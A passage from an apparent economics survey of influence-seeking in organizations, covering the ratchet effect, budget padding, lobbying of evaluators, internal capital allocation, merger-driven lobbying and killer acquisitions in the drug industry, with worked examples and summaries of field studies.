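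Talent hoarding concerns influence because good staff are a resource, but the managers in Haegele's study were keeping people they already had. Haegele didn't report that they took workers from other teams or used the ones they kept to gain authority. Hoarding may even reduce a manager's influence in the long run. Keller and Dlugos (2024), in *Why you should let your favorite employee move to another team*, concluded that it is bad for the managers who do it as well as for their employees and organizations.

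### The ratchet effect

When future targets depend partly on current performance, workers hide how good they are to keep their targets low, much as a manager who hoards talent hides how good a worker is. This is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described setting targets this way as almost universal in economic planning. A Soviet factory manager who beat the plan could expect a bonus that year and a harder plan the next.

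Suppose a worker can make 120 units a year and the standard starts at 100. Each year after the first, the standard is the number of units the worker made the year before. The worker gains 1 for each unit above the standard and loses 1 for each unit below it. Each unit beyond 100 also takes extra effort, which the worker counts as a loss of 0.5.

| Output in the three years | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Worker's total |
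|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 120, 120 | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 100, 100, 120 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 120, 100, 120 | 10 | −20 | 10 | 0 |

A worker who makes 120 units in each of the three years earns a bonus of 20 in the first year and nothing after that, while the extra effort costs the worker 10 every year. The worker does better by holding back until the third year, although the firm then gets 40 fewer units. The three bonuses always add up to the third year's output minus 100, so extra units in the first two years don't raise the worker's total bonus.

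An extra unit made this year earns the worker 1 now, takes effort worth 0.5, and reduces next year's bonus by 1. The worker gains from making it only if they think they are less than 50% likely to still have the job next year. Job security therefore makes the ratchet effect worse, although it may discourage a chief executive from making wasteful investments.

Workers hold back mostly to avoid effort, and doing so gives them no staff, money or authority. They do keep some information private, much as Niskanen's official conceals a bureau's costs, but they use it to get an easier target.

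A ratchet can still affect how people divide their time between work and influence. Suppose the firm in the two-year version of the repair-shop example pays only for improvement on the previous year's result. Extra repairs in the first year then earn nothing overall, because they raise the standard for the second year by the same amount. The additional technicians raise that standard too, but they also raise the second year's result. The manager would therefore do no repair work in the first year and only gather influence, though half as much as before. This extreme result depends on the example's simple assumptions. More generally, a ratchet discourages effort that has to be repeated every year more than it discourages acquiring lasting advantages.

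### How much people hold back

Workers have long described the ratchet effect. One told Stanley Mathewson, whose study of American workplaces appeared in 1931, that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity." The size of the effect is harder to establish because employers seldom know how much their workers could have done.

*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a reorganization at CCU, Chile's largest beverage company. About 65 percent of a salesperson's pay depended on performance, and most of that depended on sales relative to a monthly goal. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units set goals as they liked. Some raised a salesperson's goal sharply after a good month, and others hardly raised it. The company then moved everyone to a single published formula, so salespeople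 whose supervisors had raised goals sharply faced less ratcheting than before, and the others faced more.

Bojilov and colleagues found that sales rose by 19 percent on average when ratcheting fell by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average supervisor and a fairly strict one. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from an average level to a high one. They estimated that removing ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, but they regarded this as an upper limit, since no firm could credibly promise never to use what it had learned.

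The new formula was still a ratchet. It based half of each monthly goal on sales in the same month of the previous year and half on sales in the three most recent months. The weights added up to one, so each extra crate sold eventually added a full crate to future goals. Daily sales under the formula were 8.3 percent lower once salespeople had reached 80 to 90 percent of their monthly goal, and 18.1 percent lower just after they met it. Some of this slowdown may have occurred because customers who bought a lot early in the month needed less later. But union leaders at CCU told the company that its goals acted as a "brake on sales."

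Other field studies suggest the same thing. According to Bojilov and colleagues, Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer found that tree planters reduced their effort by about 20 percent when told that their pay per tree would depend on how productive they were over the first few days. Hugh Macartney found that students' performance fell when schools earned bonuses for improving on earlier scores. This is consistent with teachers holding back, although Macartney couldn't observe individual teachers' effort.

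The evidence for executives is different. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, reports that companies raised managers' targets after good results, but that managers who had done well regarded their next target as less difficult. Their targets seem to have risen by less than their prospects improved. This was especially true where successful managers had more private information about the future and where long-term commitments were more credible. These managers may have kept part of what they gained from knowing more than their superiors, which would have given them a reason to perform well instead of holding back.

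Firms can weaken the ratchet by basing a person's target on the results of others. A salesperson whose goal depends on what colleagues sold can do well without raising their own target for next year. According to IESE (2015), a Spanish business school, research at a company with hundreds of branches found that targets worked best when they took account of employees in similar roles. Colleagues could agree to hold back together, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. Trust may also help. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes research by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill, who found that managers who had a trusting relationship with a subordinate didn't raise targets unfairly, and that the subordinate kept working after meeting the current target.

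### Padded budgets and truthful forecasts

A department that needs $1 million may ask for $1.15 million. If its head earns a bonus for staying within the budget, the padding makes the bonus easier to get. Superiors who expect padding tend to cut every request. A manager who asks for the true amount then gets too little, so even one who dislikes exaggerating may learn to do it.

Van der Stede (2015) pointed out in *Target ratcheting* that this problem can combine with the ratchet effect. Employees earn less for the firm than they could because a good year raises the next target, and they spend more than they need to because they fear a smaller budget.

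Padding a budget can be a way to avoid effort or a way to gain influence, depending on what the manager does with the money. One manager might pad a budget to avoid a difficult round of savings. Another might use the same money to hire an analyst and take over work from a neighboring department. The two requests would look identical, so researchers who measure only the padding can't tell which motive lies behind it.

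A manager has reason to make a sales forecast too low if superiors use it to set a target, and too high if they use it to decide which departments get money for expansion. If they use it for both, the errors may partly cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the manager was honest.

Planners have tried to reward honest forecasts. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) argued in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that the planner's lack of information, the problem in Arrow's factory example, justifies schemes in which the planner doesn't fix the firm's output directly. A Soviet reform of the early 1970s let factories propose their own targets and rewarded them for proposing ambitious ones.

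A simple version pays the factory manager 2 for each unit forecast, plus 1 for each unit produced above the forecast, minus 3 for each unit short of it. Suppose the factory can produce 120 units.

- A forecast of 100 earns 200, plus 20 for the extra units, or 220.
- A forecast of 120 earns 240.
- A forecast of 130 earns 260, minus 30 for the shortfall, or 230.

The manager earns the most by forecasting honestly. An extra unit of output earns more if the manager promised it, but failing to deliver a promised unit loses more than the promise earned. If the manager is unsure what the factory can produce, the best forecast under these rates is the level that output is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

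The scheme works for a single year, but the planner learns from the manager's forecast. Suppose that next year the planner pays only for units forecast above a base, and raises the base by 20 because the factory can produce 120. The honest manager earned 40 more this year than a manager who forecast and produced only 100, but will earn 40 less next year, so the extra effort brings no gain. The planner could promise not to use the information, but will be tempted to break the promise after learning what the factory can produce. Freixas and colleagues considered time crucial to how such schemes work.

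Michael Jensen later proposed a simpler remedy, that companies pay managers for their results at the same rate whether or not they met the budget. A low target would then not increase a manager's pay. But managers would still have a reason to exaggerate when asking for staff or equipment, because these can improve their results. Removing the target from the pay formula therefore addresses the motive to avoid effort better than the motive to gain resources.

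### Sharing knowledge with coworkers

Employees can withhold information from colleagues as well as superiors. A salesperson who has found a good way to handle reluctant customers might keep it quiet to stand out and be harder to replace. That would be a clear case of seeking influence, since the salesperson would be sacrificing some of the firm's sales to make their own position more secure.

In a field experiment at an American sales call center, published in 2020, Jason Sandvik, Richard Saouma, Nathan Seegert and Christopher Stanton tested how much such reluctance matters. They randomly paired sales agents. Some pairs held structured meetings in which they were encouraged to ask each other for advice. Others received a bonus based on their combined sales, which gave each agent a financial reason to help the other.

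The meetings raised average sales by more than 20 percent, and the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The joint bonuses also raised sales, but only temporarily. The main obstacle seems to have been that agents didn't ask each other about their methods, perhaps because they found it embarrassing or didn't know whom to approach. If agents had been guarding their methods to protect their position, paying them to share should have helped more than encouraging their colleagues to ask.

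Management had arranged the meetings, so an agent who refused to help would have stood out. An agent could also have shared routine advice and withheld the best methods. Helping a colleague probably had little downside for these agents, whereas two employees competing for the same promotion would have more reason to withhold help.

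## Effort spent on the people who evaluate and allocate

Besides withholding help from each other, employees competing for a promotion can try to win the favor of the person who will choose between them. Some probably do, but it is less clear how much useful work this effort displaces or how far an organization can discourage it.

### Why managers don't just stop listening

Milgrom argues that managers' discretion invites influence activities partly because employees care what their managers decide. After joining a firm, people may find themselves with a different boss, a worse office or duller work. Wages usually don't adjust to make up for such changes, and employees can't easily change employers. If wages made up for every change, employees wouldn't care about these decisions.

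Suppose a firm must send one of two accountants to a remote office. Choosing the right one is worth $1,000 to the firm, but each accountant would give up $10,000 to stay. If the manager will hear arguments, each accountant might well spend $3,000 worth of working time preparing them. The firm then loses $6,000 of work to improve a decision by at most $1,000. It would do better to toss a coin or send whoever joined most recently. Milgrom recommended limiting managers' discretion over decisions like this one, which matter a great deal to employees and very little to the organization. The argument doesn't apply to decisions that matter a great deal to the firm, such as choosing the head of its largest division.

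Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, studied decisions that depend on information from employees. The employees who know most about the options often have a personal stake in the choice. A manager who listens to them gives them a reason to slant what they report, but may choose badly without their information. The organization can restrict who takes part in the decision, use criteria that favor people who do their current work well, or pay people directly to spend their time productively. In Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, an efficient organization uses this kind of pay only as a last resort.

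A firm can also reduce how much depends on the decision. Suppose two analysts are competing for a post that pays an extra $20,000, and each hour spent polishing credentials raises an analyst's chance of getting it by 1 percentage point, at the other's expense. An hour is worth $200 to the analyst who spends it. If both spend 20 hours, their chances are even again and the firm has lost 40 hours of work. If the post paid only $5,000 more, an hour would be worth $50, and the analysts would have much less reason to polish their credentials.

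In Milgrom and Roberts's interpretation, Japanese firms could involve employees in decisions without inviting much lobbying because they paid people of the same age similar wages and promoted them largely by seniority. Under such policies, however, valued employees may quit to get a raise, and less qualified people may end up in key posts.

A manager can sometimes correct for slanted information by considering what each informant wants. Milgrom and Roberts thought the US Congress couldn't do this with military spending, because rivalry between the services, individual careers and real concern for national security could all motivate the same request.

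Employees lobby managers because managers can change decisions, and they would do so even if no manager were vain or corrupt and all of them decided wisely. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that such lobbying helps explain why some acquisitions fail. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said that Tenneco had to "ensure internal equity" and apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers and 25 percent of its exploration staff.

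Milgrom and Roberts suspected that employees elsewhere in Tenneco had coveted Houston's pay, or that executives had seen a chance to cut it. Neither group could have influenced that pay before the acquisition. But people leave after takeovers for many reasons, and the case contains no direct evidence of lobbying.

### Hiding the evaluator's identity

Influence activities are hard to study because people tend to hide them, and because an employee who makes tea for the boss may just be friendly. A Chinese government program called "3+1 Supports" made them easier to study. It hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year for two-year posts in rural townships, where they work as government clerks, primary school teachers or nurses. Most hope for a permanent post afterwards. Each graduate has two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader. Both assign work, but only one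 evaluates the graduate, who normally knows which one.

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which two provincial governments let the researchers change this arrangement for all 3,785 graduates the governments employed in September 2017. For two-thirds of the graduates, the researchers picked one supervisor at random as the evaluator and told the graduate at the start of the year. They told the other third that they would choose at random at the end of the year, so each supervisor had an even chance of deciding the graduate's future. They did not tell the supervisors in either group. In June 2018 both supervisors rated each graduate from 1 to 7, but only the evaluator's rating counted. Up to five colleagues also rated each graduate anonymously.

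De Janvry and colleagues' model explains why hiding the evaluator might help. A graduate divides a fixed working day between work that both supervisors value, tasks that matter to only one of them, and personal favors. Suppose the day has nine hours, the evaluator values an hour of each activity at 1, and spending *h* hours on an activity costs the graduate *h*²/6. A graduate who knows which supervisor is the evaluator spends three hours on each activity. If the evaluator is hidden, an hour aimed at one supervisor has an even chance of counting, so its expected value falls to 0.5, while an hour of shared work is still worth 1. The graduate then spends four hours on shared work and two and a half on each of the other activities. Useful work, which includes tasks for a single supervisor, rises from 6 hours to 6.5.

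The experiment confirmed that graduates who knew which supervisor would evaluate them got better ratings from that supervisor than from the other. Switching the evaluator from one supervisor to the other changed the gap between their ratings by 0.31 points, or 0.24 standard deviations. This is twice the average advantage, because the switch lowers one supervisor's rating and raises the other's. The evaluator therefore rated the same graduate about 0.16 points higher on average than the other supervisor did. When graduates didn't know who would evaluate them, the evaluator's ratings were not significantly different from the other supervisor's.

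The higher ratings don't seem to come from evaluators taking a special interest in the graduates. About two-thirds of the supervisors in the group with known evaluators didn't learn whether they had been chosen until they finished their ratings, and the advantage was almost the same whether or not they knew. Evaluators also reported assigning no more tasks than other supervisors did.

The graduates, however, described their work differently. When they knew which supervisor was the evaluator, they attributed 3 percentage points more of their tasks to that supervisor and were 7 points more likely to say that their most important task came from that supervisor. They also reported improving more in the areas the evaluator considered important. None of these patterns appeared when the evaluator was hidden. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence on ratings, because it relies on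 the graduates' own accounts and the three results together are only marginally significant.

De Janvry and colleagues couldn't observe personal favors, which they say might include picking up a supervisor's children from school or paying a bribe. But graduates with a hidden evaluator were 3 percentage points less likely to name their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job, compared with an average of 15 percent. They were also slightly more likely to believe that hard work paid off.

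An evaluator from the same county as the graduate gave a rating 0.19 points higher if the graduate knew who the evaluator was, but no higher if the graduate didn't. If supervisors had just preferred people from home, the advantage should have appeared in both groups. De Janvry and colleagues conclude that a shared hometown made it easier for graduates to win a supervisor over.

### What hiding the evaluator did for the work

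| Measure | Sample average | Change when the evaluator was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | 5.23 | +0.22 |
| Evaluator's rating (1–7) | 5.19 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Other supervisor's rating (1–7) | 5.11 | +0.22 |
| Colleagues who favored a permanent post | 87% | +3.5 points |
| Monthly pay, all graduates | 2,104 yuan | +49 yuan |
| Monthly pay, nurses | 1,852 yuan | +116 yuan |

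De Janvry et al. compare the improvement in colleagues' ratings to the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The evaluators' satisfaction did not change significantly, presumably because they lost some special attention but gained from better work overall.

On average, 71 percent of colleagues placed the graduate they were rating in the top 10 percent of the organization. This generosity alone can't explain why they preferred graduates who didn't know which supervisor would evaluate them, but resentment might. Colleagues who saw a graduate courting a supervisor could have marked the graduate down even if the work was just as good. They do seem to have noticed the courting. According to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), when the graduate knew who the evaluator was, colleagues asked which supervisor would be more positive picked the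 evaluator 57 percent of the time.

The pay figures are less open to this objection, because bonuses depended on things like attendance and overtime. Nurses earned about 20 yuan for each additional night shift, so their extra pay was equivalent to that for nearly six more night shifts a month. That estimate is imprecise, since it comes from only 193 nurses.

About a quarter of the graduates left the study before the final survey, mostly because they or their supervisors had changed jobs. Hiding the evaluator's identity didn't affect how many left, and the main findings on ratings held up when de Janvry and colleagues accounted for these departures. Each additional point from the evaluator raised a graduate's chance of a permanent post by about 7 percentage points, while the other supervisor's rating made no detectable difference.

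This is strong evidence that people direct effort toward whoever's opinion determines their reward. It is weaker evidence about whether they accumulate influence for later use. The secure job the graduates wanted was the reward itself, and nothing suggests they courted supervisors to gain staff, money or authority. Much of the effort they redirected also went into real work, although it was work that one supervisor happened to care about.

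De Janvry and colleagues note that hiding the evaluator's identity might not improve performance if one supervisor is a better judge of it and the organization can reliably make that person the evaluator.

### Who gets the capital inside a company

The head of a division depends on headquarters for money to invest. Duchin and Sosyura cite a survey of executives in which the chief executive's opinion of a division's manager was the second most important factor in allocating capital, after the estimated value of the projects. The person who evaluates a manager may therefore also decide how much the manager controls.

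Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010), in *Opening the Black Box*, used five years of internal accounts from a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees to compare the approved and actual investment of its 20 business units. They also measured the power and connections of the 43 people who ran those units during that time, based on their careers at the firm, their social networks, their similarity to the chief executive, and a survey about networking.

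The units invested less than their approved budgets about 85 percent of the time. Glaser and colleagues interpret this as deliberate padding, which gave managers permission to spend more if extra cash became available. Headquarters received such windfalls eight times, when it sold stakes in companies whose businesses were largely unrelated to the units'. The average windfall was about two and a half times the conglomerate's yearly investment.

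The units hadn't known about these windfalls when they planned their budgets, and headquarters learned little from the sales about which units had good projects. In quarters with a windfall, investment rose by about 40 percent on average, but the increase was about 40 percent larger for the more powerful managers than for their peers. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that powerful managers overinvested and that their units performed worse afterwards. Headquarters was therefore probably not just giving the extra money to its best managers.

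Managers' power seems to have mattered most where the rules were loosest. Managers negotiated the annual budget through a long formal process, whereas spending decisions during the year were quicker and left more room for favors. Duchin and Sosyura point out that in this study managers' influence had little effect on planned investment. This fits Milgrom's argument about discretion, although we can't tell from one conglomerate how common the pattern is.

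Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, studied a much larger group, the division managers of S&P 500 companies. Managers who shared a past employer, school or nonprofit with the chief executive received 9.2 percent more capital than similar managers who didn't, or about $5.3 million more a year. Formal signs of influence, such as seniority or a seat on the board, had no significant effect.

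Duchin and Sosyura tested whether well-connected managers received more capital because the chief executive had put them in charge of divisions that needed more. They studied managers who kept their posts when the company changed its chief executive. These managers' divisions stayed the same, but their connections to the top changed, and so did the capital they received. Duchin and Sosyura attribute about a third of the connected managers' advantage to the divisions they were appointed to and the rest to the capital they received after their appointment.

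Extra money for a friend may be well spent, since a chief executive may trust a former colleague's forecasts more or understand them better. Duchin and Sosyura found that connections were associated with less efficient investment and lower company value where shareholders had weak control over management. Connections were associated with more efficient investment and higher company value where outsiders found the company hard to assess, as one would expect if connections helped information reach the top. Gaspar and Massa (2011), in *The Role of Commonality between CEO and Divisional Managers*, also found that connected managers received more investment in US companies between 1996 and 2004, and that their divisions' investment depended less on the divisions' own cash.

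Connections can also protect a manager's job. In a sample of large public companies from 2000 to 2015, division managers with a tie to the chief executive were about 40 percent less likely to leave in a way that looked involuntary. *Protecting Your Friends* suggests that chief executives may judge their friends too kindly or work better with them.

Managers can have connections to the chief executive without having engaged in influence activities, for example because they attended the same university. When Duchin and Sosyura repeated their analysis without the ties that managers had formed while working at the company, which are the ones they might have cultivated for gain, the results were similar. Their study is therefore good evidence that influence brings resources, but weak evidence that managers neglect their work to gain it. Glaser and colleagues come closer to testing the second claim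 because they asked about networking in their survey, but they don't show how much work it displaced.

Favors can also go to people a chief executive doesn't know well. Xuan (2009), in *Empire-Building or Bridge-Building*, studied new chief executives of companies with several divisions. Divisions where they had never worked received significantly more investment than those they had risen through. The difference was larger when the chief executive had less authority or the unfamiliar divisions had more bargaining power. Xuan concluded that new chief executives used the budget to win cooperation.

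In Xuan's account, the chief executive, who allocates the money, is the one seeking influence. Division managers may receive more without lobbying, because the chief executive needs their support. Xuan's findings don't necessarily contradict Duchin and Sosyura's, because a chief executive could favor an old classmate while also trying to win over a division whose staff suspect the new boss will neglect them.

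### Paying for measured results instead

If evaluations based on opinion encourage influence activities, an organization could try to reward measured results instead. A nurse who earns 20 yuan for a night shift can't get more for it by flattering the supervisor. But a count of shifts measures attendance, not how well patients recover, so it has the weakness that Holmstrom and Milgrom identified in school tests. The Chinese program often lacked even an imperfect measure like this, because its teachers tended to get younger classes or subjects such as art and music, which had no school-wide exams.

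Even when rewards depend on measured results, managers can try to influence the people who choose the measure, set the target and decide whether a bad year was the manager's fault. There is little evidence of how hard the English hospitals and American training centers lobbied the officials who wrote their targets. But lobbying over a rule that applies to everyone for years may be more worthwhile than lobbying over one manager's annual rating.

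A manager paid on a perfectly objective measure of profit may still have reason to lobby for resources, because someone at headquarters must judge which projects to fund. Suppose the head of a unit earns 1 percent of its profit, and a $10 million project would add $400,000 a year to that profit. The manager gains $4,000 a year if headquarters approves the project, even if the company could have earned $800,000 by investing the money elsewhere.

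Headquarters could remove this temptation by charging the unit 8 percent a year for the capital it uses. The same project would then reduce the unit's measured profit by $400,000 and cost the manager $4,000. Milgrom and Roberts describe universities that similarly make each school cover its own costs. Faculties still complain that other schools are better off, but they have less to gain from complaining because the university can't easily move money between schools, even when doing so would be a good idea.

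Paying for results would therefore probably reduce efforts to please an evaluator more than efforts to win resources. None of these studies compared the same employees under ratings and under measured results, so the size of either change is unknown. A study of the Nigerian civil service by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger, cited by de Janvry and colleagues, gives some reason for caution. It found that organizations that used incentives and monitoring more completed fewer public projects, especially where officials were more experienced. Experienced officials may have learned to exploit the incentives and monitoring, although organizations with poor records may also have adopted more monitoring.

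According to *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey of chief financial officers, top managers know that division heads may act opportunistically, and counter this with layers of approval, reporting requirements and pay schemes. But they still rely heavily on their own assessment of each division manager's ability when deciding what to fund.

Hiding part of the rule might help with measures as it did with evaluators. De Janvry and colleagues cite theoretical work by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, in which uncertainty about how a scheme will calculate pay can reduce gaming. An employee who doesn't know which of two measures will count has less reason to neglect either. But employees who dislike risk may want higher pay in return, and an employer who keeps the formula secret has to persuade them that it won't change the formula after seeing the results.

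## Firms that turn profit into market and political power

Companies face incentives separate from those of their employees. A profitable company can grow, and one that keeps losing money eventually closes. A company's results depend on its customers, its rivals and the governments that regulate it.

Profit is an imperfect measure of what a company does for its customers. It rises when the company makes a better product, but also when a rival disappears or the government puts a tariff on imports. Shareholders gain in all three cases. In the last two, the losers are customers and the public, who never hired the company and can't rewrite its contract. The company can also spend its profit on gaining more influence, so it's harder to separate a reward for results from a reward of greater power than it is with a salesperson's bonus.

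### The Medici vicious circle

In a 2017 paper, the economist Luigi Zingales argued that market power and political power can reinforce each other. A company with market power can charge well above its costs without losing customers to rivals. It can spend some of the profit on gaining political influence, then use that influence to obtain rules that keep rivals out. Zingales called this the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence.

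Companies in highly competitive markets have little reason to seek political power and little spare profit to pay for it, according to a summary of Zingales's argument in ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog. For example, if $1 million of lobbying could win a tariff worth $20 million to the steel industry, a mill with 2 percent of national sales would gain only $400,000. It would do better to spend the money on a furnace that saves $1.3 million. A mill with 60 percent of sales would gain $12 million from the same tariff.

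Even the $20 million might not last, because competing mills would cut their prices to win each other's customers. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) models this effect. In the model, companies first lobby a regulator for a rule that raises demand for their products, such as a tariff on a foreign substitute, and then compete with each other. The regulator would prefer not to have the rule, so the companies must offer enough in campaign contributions, information or other favors to make up for it.

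For example, suppose each unit costs 1 to make and the price is 11 + *R* − *Q*, where *Q* is the industry's total output and *R* is the strength of the rule. Lobbying for a rule of strength *R* costs *R*². With *n* identical companies, the industry's profit before lobbying is *n*(10 + *R*)²/(*n* + 1)², and the companies choose the rule that leaves them the most profit after lobbying.

| Competing companies | Profit with no rule | Strength of the rule | Lobbying | Profit after lobbying |
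|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 28.6 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 33.3 |

If the two companies merge, lobbying rises by 36 percent, although the customers and costs do not change. The ten companies lobby very little, even though the example assumes they cooperate perfectly in dealing with the regulator. If each waited for the others to pay, they would lobby even less.

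The model assumes that every company in the industry wants the same rule. But rivals sometimes lobby against each other, and a merger between them would make that spending pointless. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether mergers increase lobbying.

### Whether merged companies lobby more

Cowgill and colleagues used US federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 to study how lobbying spending changes when companies merge. A merged company usually spends more than either of its parts did, just because it is bigger, so they compared the companies' combined spending before the merger with the merged company's spending afterward, adjusting for revenue.

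After the average merger, the companies' total lobbying spending rose by about $140,000 a year. But something else, such as new foreign competition, might have led companies both to merge and to lobby more. Cowgill and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from merger waves, periods when many companies in an industry combine. They predicted each company's mergers from the waves in the industries where it started out, and measured the lobbying that followed the predicted mergers. This gave an increase of about $300,000 a year. The second method has a weakness too, since a change in regulation can set off a merger wave and also give companies a new reason to lobby. The first estimate held up when they allowed for anything that affected a whole industry in a given half-year.

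The increase was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts. Companies didn't noticeably increase their lobbying in the six months before a merger, so they probably weren't just seeking approval for it. They also didn't talk more about political risks with investors afterwards, as they might have if the merger had made them a political target.

Eighty-four percent of companies never lobbied during the period, even when Cowgill and colleagues counted merging companies together. A merger raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying operation by about 1.5 percentage points in the first estimate and 7 in the second. Companies that set one up lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining half-years.

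This is fairly good evidence that market power leads to political effort, the first half of Zingales's circle. The spending records don't show whether the companies got the rules they wanted, so they are not evidence for the second half. Cowgill and colleagues call their results "far from conclusive."

Comparisons between industries point the other way. In *Testing Political Antitrust*, McCarty and Shahshahani (2023) examined the fear that large corporations are using their growing economic power to capture the government. They found that lobbying was no more concentrated in industries dominated by a few companies than in other industries, and took no larger share of revenue. Bigger companies spent more dollars on lobbying but a smaller share of their revenue.

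Both findings could be right. Some industries, such as weapons manufacturing, depend on the government no matter how many companies they contain, and such differences between industries could hide the effect of a merger. The effect is also small. The merging companies in Cowgill and colleagues' data had combined revenues averaging about $6 billion a year. They spent about $670,000 a year on lobbying, or 11 cents for every $1,000 of revenue, and a merger added roughly 2 cents to that.

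### Buying a rival's drug and abandoning it

A company can also protect its market without government help. In 2013 the drug company Questcor, which had a monopoly on a hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions, bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and never developed it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studied how often drug companies do this.

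Suppose an established company earns $100 million from a drug. A start-up could spend $15 million to finish a competing drug that has an even chance of working, and if it works, each company will earn $40 million. The start-up expects to make $5 million, so it will go ahead. The established company expects to lose $30 million. If it owned both drugs, it could earn $120 million from them. Finishing the second drug would therefore add only $10 million to its earnings on average, less than the $15 million it would cost. The established company therefore gains by buying the start-up for between $5 million and $30 million and abandoning the project.

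Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects over about 25 years. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same way. After an acquisition, overlapping projects had a 13.4 percent chance of showing any development activity in a given year, compared with 17.5 percent for other acquired projects. Before the acquisition, the two groups had similar rates of development activity.

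The gap was much wider where the buyer had few competitors. In those markets, overlapping projects were 36 percent less likely than other acquired projects to show development activity. In markets with more competing drugs, the difference was not statistically significant. An established company that already shares its market with several others loses less when another competitor enters.

If a killer acquisition always ends development, and other overlapping projects continue at the usual rate for acquired projects, then 23.4 percent of overlapping acquisitions were made to eliminate a competitor. That is 5.3 percent of all the acquisitions, or about 46 a year. With a different assumption about the usual rate, the share of all acquisitions rises to 7.4 percent.

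Cunningham and colleagues did not observe the buyers' motives, and they usually had to infer from a lack of recorded activity that a project had ended. They did find evidence against several innocent explanations. The pattern was at least as strong when the target had only one drug, so buyers weren't just picking the best of several projects. Only 22 percent of the targets' inventors went to work for the buyer, which makes it unlikely that buyers mainly wanted the staff. Competition also made a large difference, which would be hard to explain if companies with similar drugs were just quicker to recognize a hopeless project once they saw the data.

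Companies were almost four times more likely to buy a project if it overlapped with something they already had. Executives often gain personally from acquisitions, so the purchases might have served them and not the company, but an executive who only wanted to run a larger company would have little reason to prefer overlapping projects. Killer acquisitions are therefore some of the better evidence that rewarding profit can by itself lead an organization to seek a more secure position instead of doing useful work.

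### How little companies spend on politics

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics, given how much the government had to hand out. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) updated the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Defense contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense procurement. By one estimate, sugar producers saved their subsidy in 1985 with $192,000 in contributions. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar contributed.

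Companies contribute less than they would if returns like that were common. Forty percent of the 500 largest US companies had no political action committee, a fund through which a company's managers and employees donate to candidates. Only 4 percent of the committees' contributions to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit.

Campaign contributions may not buy much influence. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on how contributions affected votes in Congress. Three-quarters of the estimates showed either no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. In their own analysis of votes that mattered to business between 1978 and 1994, the effect disappeared once they followed the same legislators over time. They concluded that most donors give for much the same reasons that people give to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the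 nearly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections.

These findings cover campaign contributions, a small part of what companies spend on politics. In Cowgill and colleagues' data, the average company spent 24 times as much on lobbying as its political action committee gave to campaigns. A company may also want something that never comes to a recorded vote, such as a change to one clause of a bill or a favorable ruling from an agency. The figures end in 2000, a decade before the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend unlimited amounts of their own money on election advertising.

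Still, large companies probably don't regard politics as their main route to profit, given how little they spend on lobbying. American drug manufacturers spent about 11 percent of their sales on research and development in 2014, roughly a thousand times the share of revenue that the merging companies spent on lobbying. This comparison exaggerates the difference in importance if influence needs less money than research does.

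### When influence pays better than work

Whether a company seeks influence seems to depend on how much competition it faces, whether anyone can stop it or grant what it wants, and how long any advantage would last. A company that faces many rivals, deals with officials who won't grant favors, and expects any advantage to disappear within a year will usually do better by improving its product.

Patents provide a test of how much duration matters. Once a drug's patent expires, other manufacturers can sell cheap copies, so a company whose patent is about to expire has little left to protect. Cunningham and colleagues found that buyers were less likely to abandon overlapping projects if the patent on their own drug had under five years to run. The sample was fairly small, and the result depends on how they adjusted for the projects' age.

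Companies also seem to take advantage of gaps in antitrust oversight. In the United States, they must report acquisitions above a certain value to the antitrust authorities before completing them. Cunningham and colleagues found that acquisitions of drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own clustered just below that value, while other acquisitions did not. Of the projects bought in deals just below the threshold, 1.8 percent reached the market, compared with 9.1 percent of those just above it. They found no such gap around a lower value they chose for comparison.

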